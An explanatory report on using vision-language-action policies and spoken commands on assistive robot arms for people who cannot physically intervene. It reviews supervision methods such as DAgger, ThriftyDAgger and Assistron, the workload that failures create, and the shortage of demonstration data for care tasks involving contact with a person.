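# Learned control policies and spoken commands on assistive robot arms whose users cannot physically intervene

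## Assistive arms, their users and the move to learned policies

An assistive arm is a robot arm that does everyday physical tasks for a person with limited use of their own arms. It typically has six or seven joints and a gripper, and is mounted on a wheelchair, a table or a wheeled base. For decades, users have steered these arms with joysticks or triggered preprogrammed motions. Research groups are now testing learned policies instead. A learned policy is a trained function that maps camera images and the robot's state to the robot's next movements. Many newer policies also take instructions in ordinary language.

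A person in a power wheelchair, with a robot arm beside the armrest and a cup of water on the tray, might say, "Bring the cup to my mouth." The arm has to find the cup, grip it firmly enough to lift it without crushing it, carry it level, and stop at the person's lips, even if their head moves in the meantime. *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* (Try, Schöllmann and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which potential users gave eating and drinking high priority.

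The task also involves moving a machine towards the face of a person who may be unable to move away. A "user who cannot intervene" is a person who cannot push the arm away, move out of its reach or press an ordinary stop button in time, though they may still speak, blink, click or move their head. Many people who use assistive arms can intervene, and studies often recruit them.

### Users and the abilities they keep

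A spinal cord injury high in the neck weakens or paralyses all four limbs, a condition called tetraplegia or quadriplegia. How much movement remains depends on the level of the injury. A person injured at the fifth neck segment (C5) can usually still move the shoulders and bend the elbows, but has no useful grip. People with higher injuries may be able to move only the head and face, and some need a ventilator. People with tetraplegia can generally still speak, though weak breathing can make their speech quiet.

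Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) progressively destroys the nerve cells that drive the muscles. A person with ALS may at first be able to use a joystick and speak clearly, then lose both abilities, while eye movement tends to last longest. Some people with muscular dystrophies, which are inherited diseases of the muscle itself, can still work a tiny joystick with one thumb years after they last raised an arm. A stroke in the brainstem can leave a person fully aware but able only to blink and move the eyes up and down. Cerebral palsy, which comes from damage to the developing brain, often causes stiff or involuntary movement, so a hurried attempt to hit a button can be late or hit the wrong thing. Many people with cerebral palsy or ALS have dysarthria, which is slurred, weak or irregular speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles.

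For a robot that takes spoken commands, the important difference among users is whether they can speak, with dysarthria covering a wide range in between. Somebody with a C5 injury can ask for the cup aloud and shout if it comes too fast, but somebody who has lost speech needs another way to do both. *Eye-Tracking-Driven Control in Daily Task Assistance for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Fischer-Janzen, Wendt and Van Laerhoven, 2026) describes a system controlled by gaze alone. The user looks for a set time at a "Drink" pictogram stuck to the cup, and the robot then plans the grasp and the path. The system uses only a pair of eye-tracking glasses and a camera on the robot, because such users already depend on devices like speech computers and ventilators.

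In *Controlling a robotic arm for functional tasks using a wireless head-joystick*, a child born without limbs used head movements to steer all seven degrees of freedom of an arm, grasped a paper cup and drank from it through a straw. The child controlled the arm's motion continuously. An input that is good enough for requesting the cup, such as a long look at a pictogram, may be much too slow for stopping the arm.

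### Wheelchair-mounted arms and mobile manipulators

The best-known wheelchair-mounted arm is the Jaco, from the Canadian company Kinova. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes it as one of the few robots that people have adopted for daily use. According to the paper, the fixed mounting limits where and in what posture the arm can help. For example, it is not much use when the user is in bed.

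A mobile manipulator is an arm on its own wheeled base. Hello Robot's Stretch, a slim arm on a mast, is a common research example. It can fetch a cup from the kitchen and work beside a bed, but it has to drive through the home. It also has to approach the user, whereas a wheelchair-mounted arm is always close to the user's body.

Steering either of them by hand is slow. *Development of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control System for Assistive Robotic Manipulators* explains that the arm has six or seven degrees of freedom and an ordinary joystick has one or two, so the user keeps switching between modes. To grasp the cup, the user moves the gripper across the tray, switches mode to lower it, switches again to turn the wrist, and again to close the fingers. More of these adjustments are needed close to the target, where precision matters.

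### Scripted motion

In a scripted system, a programmer writes the motion as a fixed routine. The software perceives the scene, plans a path for the joints and follows it, checking preset conditions along the way.

Try and colleagues scripted the final part of the cup request, bringing the cup to the user's mouth, on a Jaco arm. A camera on the arm's wrist tracks the user's face 60 times a second, and a small sensor measures the distance to the upper lip. The controller corrects its aim and advances the cup until a strip below the rim detects contact. If the user turns their head away, the arm stops. Nine able-bodied people tested the system.

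Engineers can foresee most of what can go wrong in such a routine. Here they anticipated that the distance sensor might point past the mouth, or that a second face might enter the picture, and they wrote a remedy for each. But the routine does only one task, carrying a cup to a mouth. Filling, grasping and tilting the cup need further routines, and none of this work helps the arm open a cupboard door.

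Scripted steps have been tested more fairly with disabled users than most newer methods have. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) had twelve power wheelchair users perform a drinking task and a popcorn task in a laboratory. Users steered a table-mounted arm roughly towards an object, whose printed tag appeared as a circle on a touchscreen, then tapped the screen to start a pre-programmed fine motion. This shared control reduced operation time and workload and improved success compared with the joystick alone, but only six participants preferred it, while five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. Only three of the twelve had a severe deficit on the study's self-care scale, and everyone had to operate a joystick and a touchscreen, so the results apply poorly to people who can use neither.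 The system also required a tag on every object.

A robot arm can replay a recorded movement instead of following a hand-programmed one, but a plain replay works only if the bowl and the mouth are where they were during the recording. *Demonstration-Based Robotic Feeding Using Dynamic Movement Primitives* (2026) addresses this problem for scooping and feeding motions. A dynamic movement primitive is a set of equations that stores the shape of a recorded movement and refits it to a new start and end point. The robot uses scene information gathered before the arm starts to move, so the method does not account for a head that turns partway through.

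### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning trains the whole mapping from camera image to movement. For the cup, a person first steers the arm through the task, say fifty times, with the cup in different places. Each recording, or demonstration, stores the camera images, the joint positions and the person's command at each time step. Training then adjusts a neural network until it can take the images and joint positions from a given step and produce a command close to the person's.

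Training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ) over the recorded steps, where o is the observation, ℓ the instruction, a the demonstrator's actions and π the probability that the policy assigns to them. This objective has no term for water, lips or safe force, so the policy learns to be careful around a face only to the extent that the demonstrations show such care.

In use, the camera takes a picture, the network outputs movements, the arm carries them out, and the cycle repeats with a new picture. If the cup has slid, the new picture shows it and the network's next output can correct for it.

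Large networks are too slow to do this for every command. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used model takes about 150 milliseconds to produce one output in its original software and about 60 after optimisation. An arm may need a new command every 20 or 30 milliseconds. Most current policies therefore output an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements that the robot carries out, wholly or in part, before the policy receives a new picture. The policy cannot react to changes between pictures.

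### Vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a learned policy built on a pretrained vision-language model, which has learned from images and text what objects such as cups look like and what people call them. Engineers add an output for robot actions and train the combined model on demonstrations of many tasks.

SmolVLA is a small open example from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. It takes as input images from several cameras, a written instruction and the state of the robot's joints (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, 2025, *SmolVLA*). The vision-language part condenses these into features, which a second network, the action expert, turns into a chunk of 50 actions. The model has 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in the action expert. Its developers pretrained it on about 22,900 recorded runs from 481 public datasets, then tuned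 it for their real-robot tests with datasets of 50 demonstrations each.

The action expert uses flow matching. In training, the computer mixes a recorded chunk A with random noise ε to get M = τA + (1 − τ)ε, with τ between 0 and 1, and the network learns to output ε − A, the direction from the chunk to the noise. In use, the computer starts from pure noise and moves opposite to the predicted direction in ten steps to produce a usable chunk. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same picture and words can lead to somewhat different motions.

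How often a VLA re-plans depends on how its operators run it. In the real-robot tests, the arm carried out a full chunk of 50 actions before SmolVLA received a new picture. At 30 commands a second, this takes about 1.7 seconds, long enough for a person to turn aside and cough while the arm keeps moving the cup toward them. Shukor and colleagues also describe an asynchronous mode, in which a computer prepares the next chunk while the arm is still working through the last one. At one setting, the model receives a new picture after about 15 actions, or half a second.

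The larger π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, adds a step in words. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, have the model first write a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then generate the actions for it. With r for the user's request and s for the subtask, the model factorises as

π(a, s | o, r) = π(a | o, s) · π(s | o, r).

The request affects the actions only through the subtask. If the system turns "bring the cup to my mouth" into "pick up the bowl", the arm will reach for the bowl, however clearly the user spoke. A person can read the subtask, but not the rest of the computation.

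On its makers' robots, π0.5 sends target positions to simple motor controllers 50 times a second, with no separate path planner and no collision detection. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reports that the model outputs 50 actions per pass, which would be one second of movement at that rate. Users of the model often run shorter stretches before re-planning. In *SAPS*, for example, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-planned twice a second on a real arm.

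VLAs are attractive because they can perform many tasks with one set of weights, whereas assistive controllers have traditionally each served one narrow task, such as grasping or pouring. Users can also phrase requests freely, within what training has covered. Black and colleagues tested π0.5 in three real homes that were absent from its training data, and report that the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets. The training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6% of the examples in the first training phase came from other sources, including other robots and the web.

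An engineer can read a scripted drinking routine and list its branches before anyone uses it. A VLA has no branches to read, and it can fail in ways that nobody thought to write down. In one run that Song and colleagues describe, π0.5 picked up a pen, lost sight of the target container in the wrist camera and began to let go. Later it stayed at an open drawer after the user had asked for a grape. Letting go like this is a nuisance with a pen but much worse with a full cup above somebody's lap. Engineers can still put conventional limits on the arm's speed and reach and check them, but these don't determine what the arm does within those limits.

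### How far VLAs had reached assistive arms by late 2026

Assistive arms have not moved very far towards learned policies. *AI That Moves With You* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 papers, published up to May 2025, on large pretrained models in technology for people with mobility impairments, which it defines to include blindness and deafness. Only 3.8% of the systems targeted wheelchair users, and physical assistance made up 7.4% of the problems addressed. Prototypes have appeared since. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) used π0.5 to bring a mug to healthy volunteers, and *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) ran SmolVLA on a wheelchair-mounted arm that only laboratory members had tried.

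The models do badly when they run alone on unfamiliar tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study with able-bodied people, π0.5 by itself succeeded in 8.3% of attempts to stack cups or take a pen out of a cup with a real arm. Blending its output with the user's joystick commands raised that to between 64% and 77%, compared with 34.5% for the joystick alone. The participants watched through a webcam, which probably made steering harder than it would be at one's own tray. Song and colleagues had 17 able-bodied novices tidy a table. π0.5 completed 13.7% of the subtasks with voice commands alone and 91.3% with joystick help at the difficult moments. The joystick alone reached 96.3%, so the VLA reduced effort there but did not improve success.

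These figures are lower than those from the three homes, partly because Physical Intelligence tested a model tuned for its own robots and for household tidying, and gave credit for partial progress. The other two groups used versions tuned on DROID, an open collection of robot-arm demonstrations, and did not train them on the test tasks. The lower figures are probably the better guide to how an arm will perform on its first day with a new user whose kitchen and cup are not in any dataset.

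The clearest evidence from a disabled user comes from one 40-year-old man with a C5 injury, whoworked large joysticks and buttons with his remaining shoulder movement. Zhou and colleagues tested their system at his home. On the real arm, sharing control with π0.5 cut his task times by 15.5% and left his success rate unchanged. Yet he rated the shared modes as more work than steering alone, and he ranked plain joystick control first. Zhou and colleagues suspect that his long experience with robot arms explains this, and they had given him no training in the shared modes. Unlike the users this report is about, he could also take over at any moment.

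## What robot learning expects of a human supervisor

Robot learning usually relies on a person who watches the robot, reacts quickly, and can take over from the policy and tidy up afterwards. Researchers depend on this supervisor when training and testing a policy, and designers often assume that the user will do the same job at home.

### Supervisors in training

Demonstrations cover only the situations that a competent person gets into. If a policy trained only on demonstrations makes a small error, the arm may end up in a situation that none of them covers, which makes further errors more likely. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to supply the missing examples. Engineers train a first policy on an expert's demonstrations and run it. The expert then gives the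 right action for each situation the policy reached. The engineers add those answers to the data, retrain on all of it and repeat.

DAgger can limit how errors accumulate over a task of T steps. If a policy trained on demonstrations alone errs with probability ε per step in the expert's own situations, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. With DAgger, after enough rounds, the excess is at most about uTε_N. Here ε_N is the error of the best single policy, averaged over the situations that the successive policies reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. u is small for a missed grasp, because an expert could recover within a few steps, but large for a tipped cup, because even an expert could not undo the spill. Ross and colleagues ran their control tests on two video games, where errors carried no risk of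 injury.

Letting a half-trained policy drive a real machine while the expert only supplies labels is risky. People also give worse labels when their own commands have no effect on the machine. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the expert decide who is in control. The expert watches, takes over when the situation looks unsafe, steers back to safety and then returns control to the policy. Only these recoveries go into the new training data. The road test used a real car among simulated parked cars. The expert took over by turning the wheel and handed back control with a button, while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. A footnote rules out the method where the expert "cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations", as is the case for many users of assistive arms.

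Slow reactions would also affect the safety threshold that HG-DAgger learns. HG-DAgger trains several networks and measures how much their outputs disagree, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. It records the doubt at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of those values. If a user needs two seconds to press a switch, the system records each value two seconds late, and the threshold will probably reflect the user's reaction time as well as the danger.

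ThriftyDAgger removes the need for constant watching, because the software decides when to call the supervisor (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021, *ThriftyDAgger*). It requests help in a situation s if

Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β.

Novelty is the disagreement among several policies trained on different samples of the data. Risk is one minus a learned estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state. The risk condition catches situations that are familiar but leave little room for error, such as moving a utensil close to a person's mouth, one of the paper's examples. The supervisor sets a budget for requests, such as 1% of time steps, and the software derives the novelty and risk thresholds from it.

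In a simulation of threading a ring over a peg, a policy trained this way succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in 20 of 20 with a supervisor on call. Working alone, a policy trained with HG-DAgger succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts, and one trained by plain imitation in 24. The supervisor, who steered the robot from a keyboard, accounts for the gap between the solo and assisted scores.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) sorts existing methods into human-gated and robot-gated ones, though its own method blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions instead of switching between them. A survey, *Physical AI* (2026), cautions that thresholds for requesting help are only as good as the estimates they rely on. Even a perfectly timed request does not help a user who cannot demonstrate the right motion.

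### Supervisors in tests and in daily use

Success rates normally leave out the work people do between attempts. In *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application* (2024), Goldau, Pascher and colleagues had 24 wheelchair users at a rehabilitation trade fair use a Jaco arm to move objects from a shelf to a basket. After each trial, the study administrator drove the arm back to its starting point. In laboratory sessions described in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019), experimenters refilled the bowl after every five feeding attempts. Both practices are reasonable in a study, but at home somebody has to do these jobs.

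In *The Wouse*, Grice, Lee and colleagues reviewed earlier assistive robots and observed that trained observers in a laboratory usually remove the immediate need for a safety stop device the user can reach. Their co-author Henry Evans has quadriplegia and cannot speak after a brainstem stroke. He was also the person who tested the feeding robot at home, in over 130 feeding attempts at different times of day. The researchers designed that part of the study to see whether he could use the robot without experimenters or caregivers, which few studies attempt.

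In daily use, the supervisor's job generally falls to the user. In the gaze-controlled system of Fischer-Janzen and colleagues, the user selects a task and is then expected to "observe and correct" the robot. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes shared autonomy as leaving final authority with the person, but it also describes the input channels of people with motor impairments as low-bandwidth, noisy and tiring. A user who needs several seconds to give a command can stop only mistakes that develop more slowly than that.

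### Noticing, signalling, halting and putting things right

Intervention consists of four acts, and a user may be able to do some of them and not others.

Most users can notice that something is wrong, as long as they can see or hear the arm. Someone with a high neck injury may see every movement of an arm on their wheelchair but be unable to turn around and watch a mobile robot in the kitchen behind them. The arm can also block the view. Grice and colleagues point out that a gripper in front of the face during shaving or feeding may hide the screen the user controls the robot from.

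Signalling requires a voluntary action that a sensor can pick up, such as a shout or an eye movement. The task often blocks the channel the user depends on. An arm near the face can block a head-tracking camera's view, a razor against the cheek requires the head to stay still, and food in the mouth makes speech difficult. Grice and colleagues proposed wincing as a stop signal partly because it leaves these channels free, and because Evans can still do it. Noise and accidents can also interfere with signalling. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues worked with a man who had quadriplegia to list mishaps, including voice control failing in a noisy room, a coughing fit and a click on the wrong button.

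Able-bodied people can often end the danger themselves by pushing a light arm aside or stepping back. A user who cannot intervene depends on a sensor, software and a motor controller to turn a signal into a halt. Nanavati and colleagues also list failures of the local network and of the device that runs the control app. Either failure could leave the arm moving even if the user notices the problem and signals in time.

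When the arm makes a mistake, the supervisor may need to correct its motion or clean up the room. Many users can correct the arm if the interface lets them request a retry or steer. Steering takes effort, because most of the people interviewed for a project described in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) could command only one or two of the arm's seven degrees of freedom. Users cannot pick up a dropped cup or dry the floor by hand, so the arm or another person must do it.

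### Assistron: the user as specialist for contact

Assistron divides the work between a policy, π0.5, and a supervising user. Song and colleagues started from the observation that VLAs often choose the right object and approach it sensibly, then fail when grasping, inserting or letting go. They used π0.5 without changing its weights. The user speaks a command, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribes it, and π0.5 moves the arm towards the object. The user then takes over with a joystick for the contact.

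Two conditions trigger the handover. A small network looks at the wrist-camera picture and estimates the probability p that the gripper is about to make or break contact. At the same time, the software checks how much π0.5 plans to open or close the gripper, Δg. The user gets control if

(p > τ and |Δg| > δ) or u ≠ 0,

where τ and δ are thresholds and u is the joystick command. The second condition prevents a handover each time the arm merely passes close to something. The last term lets the user step in at any time by moving the stick. When the trigger fires, the system suspends the gripper action that π0.5 planned and alerts the user on the screen and through the joystick. It returns control after the user has completed the grasp or release.

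The contact network classified 81.2% of test pictures correctly. Its training pictures were labeled positive if they were taken in the two seconds before a gripper change, so it detects upcoming contact rather than upcoming failure. The user has to notice if the arm is heading for the wrong object.

During a handover the joystick influences the motion while π0.5 is still generating it. As in SmolVLA, generation starts from noise at t = 0 and arrives at a usable action chunk at t = 1. At each step the computer estimates the finished chunk â towards which the process is heading, and compares it with the joystick command u, repeated over the length of the chunk. It then adds a push towards the command:

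push = ((1 − t)/t) · (u − â) / (r² + σ²), with r² = (1 − t)² / ((1 − t)² + t²).

The setting σ² expresses how uncertain the user's command is. The larger it is, the less closely the arm follows the stick and the more it leaves to π0.5. Halfway through, at t = 0.5, r² is also 0.5, so the push equals the whole difference between command and estimate if σ² is 0.5, but only a fifth of it if σ² is 4.5. A larger value might suit a user with a tremor, although Song and colleagues did not test that.

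The main study had 17 able-bodied novices aged 18 to 40, 14 of them men. Each saw a picture of a tidied table and had seven minutes to reproduce it by opening a drawer, putting a grape in it, putting an avocado in a box, and standing a pen and a tube of toothpaste in two cups. Participants chose their own wording for the spoken commands. After practice, they used the joystick alone, π0.5 with voice alone, and Assistron, in random order.

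People completed slightly more subtasks with the joystick alone than with Assistron and took slightly less time, averaging 305.9 seconds against 324.5. The voice-only runs always hit the time limit. With Assistron, people steered for 41.7% of the time and spoke for 14.8%. Song and colleagues write that this halves active control time. By their averages, the reduction is two fifths, from 306 seconds of input with the joystick alone to about 183 with Assistron, if joystick users steered throughout.

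Participants found Assistron quicker, easier and less demanding than the joystick, but they trusted it less and rated it lower on how much they wanted it. People who were slow with the joystick saved the most time with Assistron (r = 0.762). This is encouraging for users who steer poorly, but results from clumsy able-bodied novices are weak evidence of how it would work for people with muscular dystrophy.

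For a person who cannot use a joystick, the study's closest condition is voice alone, which completed only 13.7% of the subtasks. The steering equation accepts a command from any device that can produce a direction, so a head-joystick could replace the hand-held one. A single switch or a blink could confirm when to close the gripper. But in the runs that Song and colleagues describe, the gripper was often in the wrong place, and a yes-or-no signal cannot move it two centimetres to the left. An unmodified Assistron would therefore bring the arm to the cup and then wait for a steering command that these users cannot give.

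### Users as supervisors

One reply is that the input channel causes these problems, not the person. In the trade-fair study by Goldau and colleagues, 16 participants steered the arm with head movements through smart glasses and eight used a joystick. Software reduced the arm's seven degrees of freedom to a few directions that suited the current situation. After a single training trial, success rates were high with every device. Three of the 24 participants had no arm or hand function. However, the system was given the objects' starting positions in advance, and the study excluded people who could not use the glasses because of their eyesight or headrest.

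Many users also want to supervise the robot. In the interviews and home visits reported in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users*, people wanted to stay in control of robotic aids at all times and were wary of mistakes that fully autonomous robots might make. Nanavati and colleagues designed their feeding robot to give users this control, so they can pause, go back or redirect it at any point. Six people who need help to eat fed themselves whole meals with it outside the laboratory, and most rated it above caregivers for independence and control. The man who helped compile the list of mishaps had for a long time let only his mother feed him, and he explained that with a robot "it would be me feeding me".

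This evidence is a good reason to keep users involved in control, but a weaker reason to make them the only safeguard. A user may want to choose the next bite without wanting to guard against a bad grasp twenty times a day, especially with a tiring input device. *Control Without Control* (2026) suggests that people may feel in control of a robot that responds to their natural signals, even when they give no explicit commands. That could reduce their workload, but feeling in control won't stop an arm that has misread a signal. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), which examined preferences for robot autonomy in household tasks, calls for work with physically disabled people because their preferences may differ.

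### Caregivers and remote operators

A caregiver in the room can do all four acts, often faster than any interface allows, and can also mop up spills. But a caregiver who has to watch the arm lift a cup could lift it instead. Constant supervision would also deny users the time alone that participants in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users* wanted. With a caregiver in another room, the user regains some privacy and waits perhaps a minute for help, but the wait can be hours if the caregiver only visits twice a day.

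A remote operator could steer the arm over a network when the software requests it. A study by Hoque and colleagues, in which ten people each supervised three simulated robots, gives a rough indication of how one person copes with several. Participants averaged 9.2 successes per session when ThriftyDAgger called them as needed, and they played a card-matching game between calls. They averaged 5.1, with no card game, when they had to watch all three robots and decide for themselves when to step in. On-call supervision therefore seems workable, though the robots spent time idle, and waiting matters more when a robot is holding a spoon at someone's lips. The simulation also leaves out network delay, wages and what residents think of being watched.

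The same paper measures the load on a supervisor as B = C(L + I), where C is the number of handovers, L the time lost in switching and I the length of each intervention. L will be large for an operator who has to make sense of an unfamiliar kitchen through a wrist camera. Costs also rise quickly, because staffing one operator's seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four 40-hour jobs. A service would therefore have to share each operator among many homes, and some requests would have to wait. Hoque and colleagues suggest allowing fewer requests at night, when operators are scarce, but a user who sleeps alone may need help most then. The operator also needs a live view of the bedroom or bathroom, often just when something embarrassing has happened.

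### A day of 20 requests

Suppose a user makes 20 requests a day and the arm completes 80% of them, an illustrative rate far above what π0.5 managed on voice commands alone in the Assistron study. Somebody must then resolve an average of four failures a day. If failures were independent, only about 1.2% of days (0.8²⁰), or roughly four a year, would pass without one. Real failures probably cluster, since an arm that cannot open a certain cupboard in the morning is unlikely to open it in the afternoon.

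Suppose the user can resolve three of the four failures by asking for another attempt or steering the gripper a little, but the fourth is a cup on the floor. If the cup falls at ten in the morning and the caregiver comes at six in the evening, the user goes eight hours without a drink unless the arm can fetch another cup.

At that rate the user needs another person's help seven times a week. If the user could still resolve three in four failures, the arm would have to complete about 97% of its 140 weekly requests to reduce this to once a week. The arm would have to complete 99.3% if the user could resolve none.

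## Where demonstrations for assistive tasks come from

The number of requests an arm completes depends heavily on the recordings its policy learned from. Researchers now have millions of recordings of robots moving objects, but very few of robots touching a person.

### General robot datasets

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of over a million recorded runs on 22 kinds of robot. Most of the skills are forms of picking something up and putting it down. One dataset comes from EDAN, a wheelchair with an arm that the user controls through muscle signals. The online catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software project, lists 104 runs for this dataset, about one in ten thousand of the whole collection, and describes them as shelf-picking tasks. These runs use an assistive arm, but the task involves no contact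 with a person.

To train their own models on such different robots, O'Neill and colleagues kept one camera view from each dataset, the written instruction, and seven numbers for the motion of the hand and gripper. The inputs did not include force, so a model trained this way can learn what wiping looks like but gets no direct information about how hard to press.

For *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) wanted more varied surroundings. Over 12 months, 50 people used virtual-reality controllers to steer identical arms, mounted on wheeled desks, in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. They recorded about 76,000 successful runs, totalling 350 hours, and also released about 16,000 failed ones. The collection protocol lists "teleoperator in camera view" among the mistakes to prevent. This keeps the operator out of the images, but probably also means that most scenes contain objects and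 no people. An arm mounted on a wheelchair, by contrast, has its user's knees, hands or face in view for much of the day.

Newer collections are larger but do not fill this gap. According to *RxBrain* (2026), AgiBot World has more than a million runs across 217 tasks in homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, and RoboCOIN has over 180,000 demonstrations of 421 tasks on two-armed robots. Care is not one of AgiBot World's five settings. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) presents a healthcare dataset that spans 20 robot platforms, but most of it is surgery. Surgical patients are usually anaesthetised, so these recordings contain little about how an awake person reacts to a robot.

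### Small datasets for assistive prototypes

Groups that build assistive prototypes add their own demonstrations. For VoiceGuard, Xiao and Cossovich tuned a separate SmolVLA module for each pair of object and destination, using 50 demonstrations per module. Zhang and colleagues tuned π0.5 for their brain-robot interface on 410 episodes, about 90 minutes of data, which one operator recorded with a gamepad across nine tasks. That averages 46 episodes per task and 13 seconds per episode, so both groups used roughly 50 demonstrations per skill.

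This work is manageable when the task is to move objects. Four objects and five destinations would need 20 VoiceGuard-style modules and 1,000 demonstrations. At 13 seconds per demonstration, that is less than four hours of robot motion, plus the time to reset the scene between runs.

Collecting varied demonstrations is harder than collecting many. Fifty runs by one operator in one room may never include a person who coughs, leans forward or has a blanket over the tray. Every run also reflects the operator's habits. If the operator always approached the mouth from the right because the stand was on that side, the policy will tend to do the same for a user who can only turn their head to the left.

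### Recordings of professional caregivers

Professional caregivers know how to handle a body safely, and several groups have recorded them at work. *OpenRoboCare* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 21 people performing 15 care tasks on two manikins. Each person did each task once, giving 315 sessions and 19.8 hours, just under four minutes per session. The paper calls all 21 occupational therapists, but 19 were final-year students and two were licensed. It also reports 31,185 "samples", but that figure is the product of 5 kinds of data, 15 tasks, 21 people and 19.8 hours, not a count of demonstrations.

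Ten of the 15 tasks are dressing or undressing. The others are giving a sponge bath, using a bedpan, brushing hair, and two transfers of the manikin with a sling lift, one from bed to wheelchair and one from wheelchair to bed. Cameras recorded the scene, glasses tracked the caregiver's gaze, markers tracked hands and head, and 44 fabric sensors on each manikin measured contact force. The therapists then divided the recordings into steps.

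The force data are especially useful because general robot datasets rarely include such measurements. Bathing typically involved light contact of about 0.1 to 2 newtons, while turning or repositioning the body could take more than 20 or 30 newtons. Caregivers often braced the manikin with a whole forearm, which a robot that senses force only at its gripper could not do safely. Caregivers also tended to look at the next body part about two seconds before touching it. When dressing the manikin in a T-shirt or vest, over 90% of them put the sleeves on first.

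The demonstrations involved no robot, however. A policy needs joint or gripper commands, so somebody has to work out what a two-fingered gripper should do where a therapist used both hands and a forearm. Liang and colleagues also left out feeding because it requires different skills and other researchers have studied it extensively, for instance in the HARMONIC dataset. *GazeAct* (2026) lists HARMONIC as 480 recordings of one task with 24 participants, and Liang and colleagues' comparison table indicates that none of them had a mobility limitation.

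Other caregiver recordings are narrower. *CRAB-H* (2026), a proposal for certifying healthcare robots, describes the SONAR dataset, in which 14 professional caregivers wore motion sensors for 61.7 hours while performing 23 nursing-home activities. These data can show that a caregiver was washing somebody, but not where the hand touched or how hard. Payne and Velazquez (2025), in *Robot Guidance Controller Dataset*, recorded force, motion and muscle activity while therapists guided real patients through raising an arm. Their dataset provides the kind of contact data missing elsewhere, but only for that one exercise.

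Ordinary video of people is much easier to collect, and it shows which objects people use and in what order. It doesn't record robot commands or forces, and a gentle wipe can look the same as one that hurts. Automatic labelling also makes mistakes on videos of caregiving. When Liang and colleagues ran a video-captioning model on 21 of their recordings, it turned "positioning the Hoyer", a make of sling lift, into "positioning the foyer".

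### Why contact with a person is hard to record

At OpenRoboCare's average length, fifty demonstrations of a care task would mean washing, dressing or lifting someone for more than three hours. This can be done with a manikin in an afternoon, but a person with a high spinal injury may get dizzy or have a drop in blood pressure if a task takes too long, and badly placed clothing can cause pressure sores. Recording a robot's failures would help train a failure detector, but it is even harder to justify when the failure involves a person's face.

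Manikins avoid these risks, but they don't flinch, cough, complain or spasm. Spasticity, which is common after spinal cord injury and in cerebral palsy, makes a muscle resist more the faster it is stretched. A caregiver who feels an elbow stiffen slows down or waits, but a manikin's elbow never stiffens. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their manikins cannot resist or help, and argue that the manikins represent fully passive care well. Their argument is reasonable for some users and tasks, but a policy trained only on limp bodies would have no example of what to do when an arm jerks.

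Two manikins also cover very little of the range of human bodies. The male one weighs 68 kilograms, while the female one is 165 centimetres tall but weighs only 17 kilograms, far less than a woman of that height. Weight affects technique as well as force. The therapists who had the heavier manikin rolled it onto its side to place the bedpan because lifting its hips took more effort. Real users also differ in ways that neither manikin reproduces, such as having a joint that no longer straightens, a feeding tube or a painful shoulder. Each force sensor covered about the area of an A5 page on average, so it could not distinguish pressure spread over a thigh from pressure on one bony point.

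Even finding the body in a picture is difficult. Liang and colleagues tested a standard pose detector on their recordings of bathing, dressing and transfers, and it scored between 0.02 and 0.03 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, because caregivers, clothes and slings hide so much of the body. After tuning on the recordings of five therapists, it scored between 0.66 and 0.82. But the tests used the same dataset with the same two manikins, and accuracy on real people in their own bedrooms could be much lower.

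Bathing, toileting and dressing are also the tasks people least want filmed. Useful recordings need several views of an undressed body, and blurring the face does not hide a distinctive scar or the layout of a bedroom. *CRAB-H* notes that, under European data-protection guidance, people visible in care recordings remain identifiable even if a code replaces their name. Consent has to cover caregivers and visitors as well as the user. A person who cannot speak needs a way to withdraw during a session. Nobody can recall an open dataset once others have downloaded it.

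### Simulated bodies

In simulation, a robot can fail repeatedly without hurting anyone, and the computer can calculate the force at every contact. Assistive Gym simulates robots that help a person with tasks such as drinking and bathing. RCareWorld adds care recipients with different mobility limitations, homes and assistive equipment. Researchers can vary limb length, weight and range of movement far more widely than they could with manikins.

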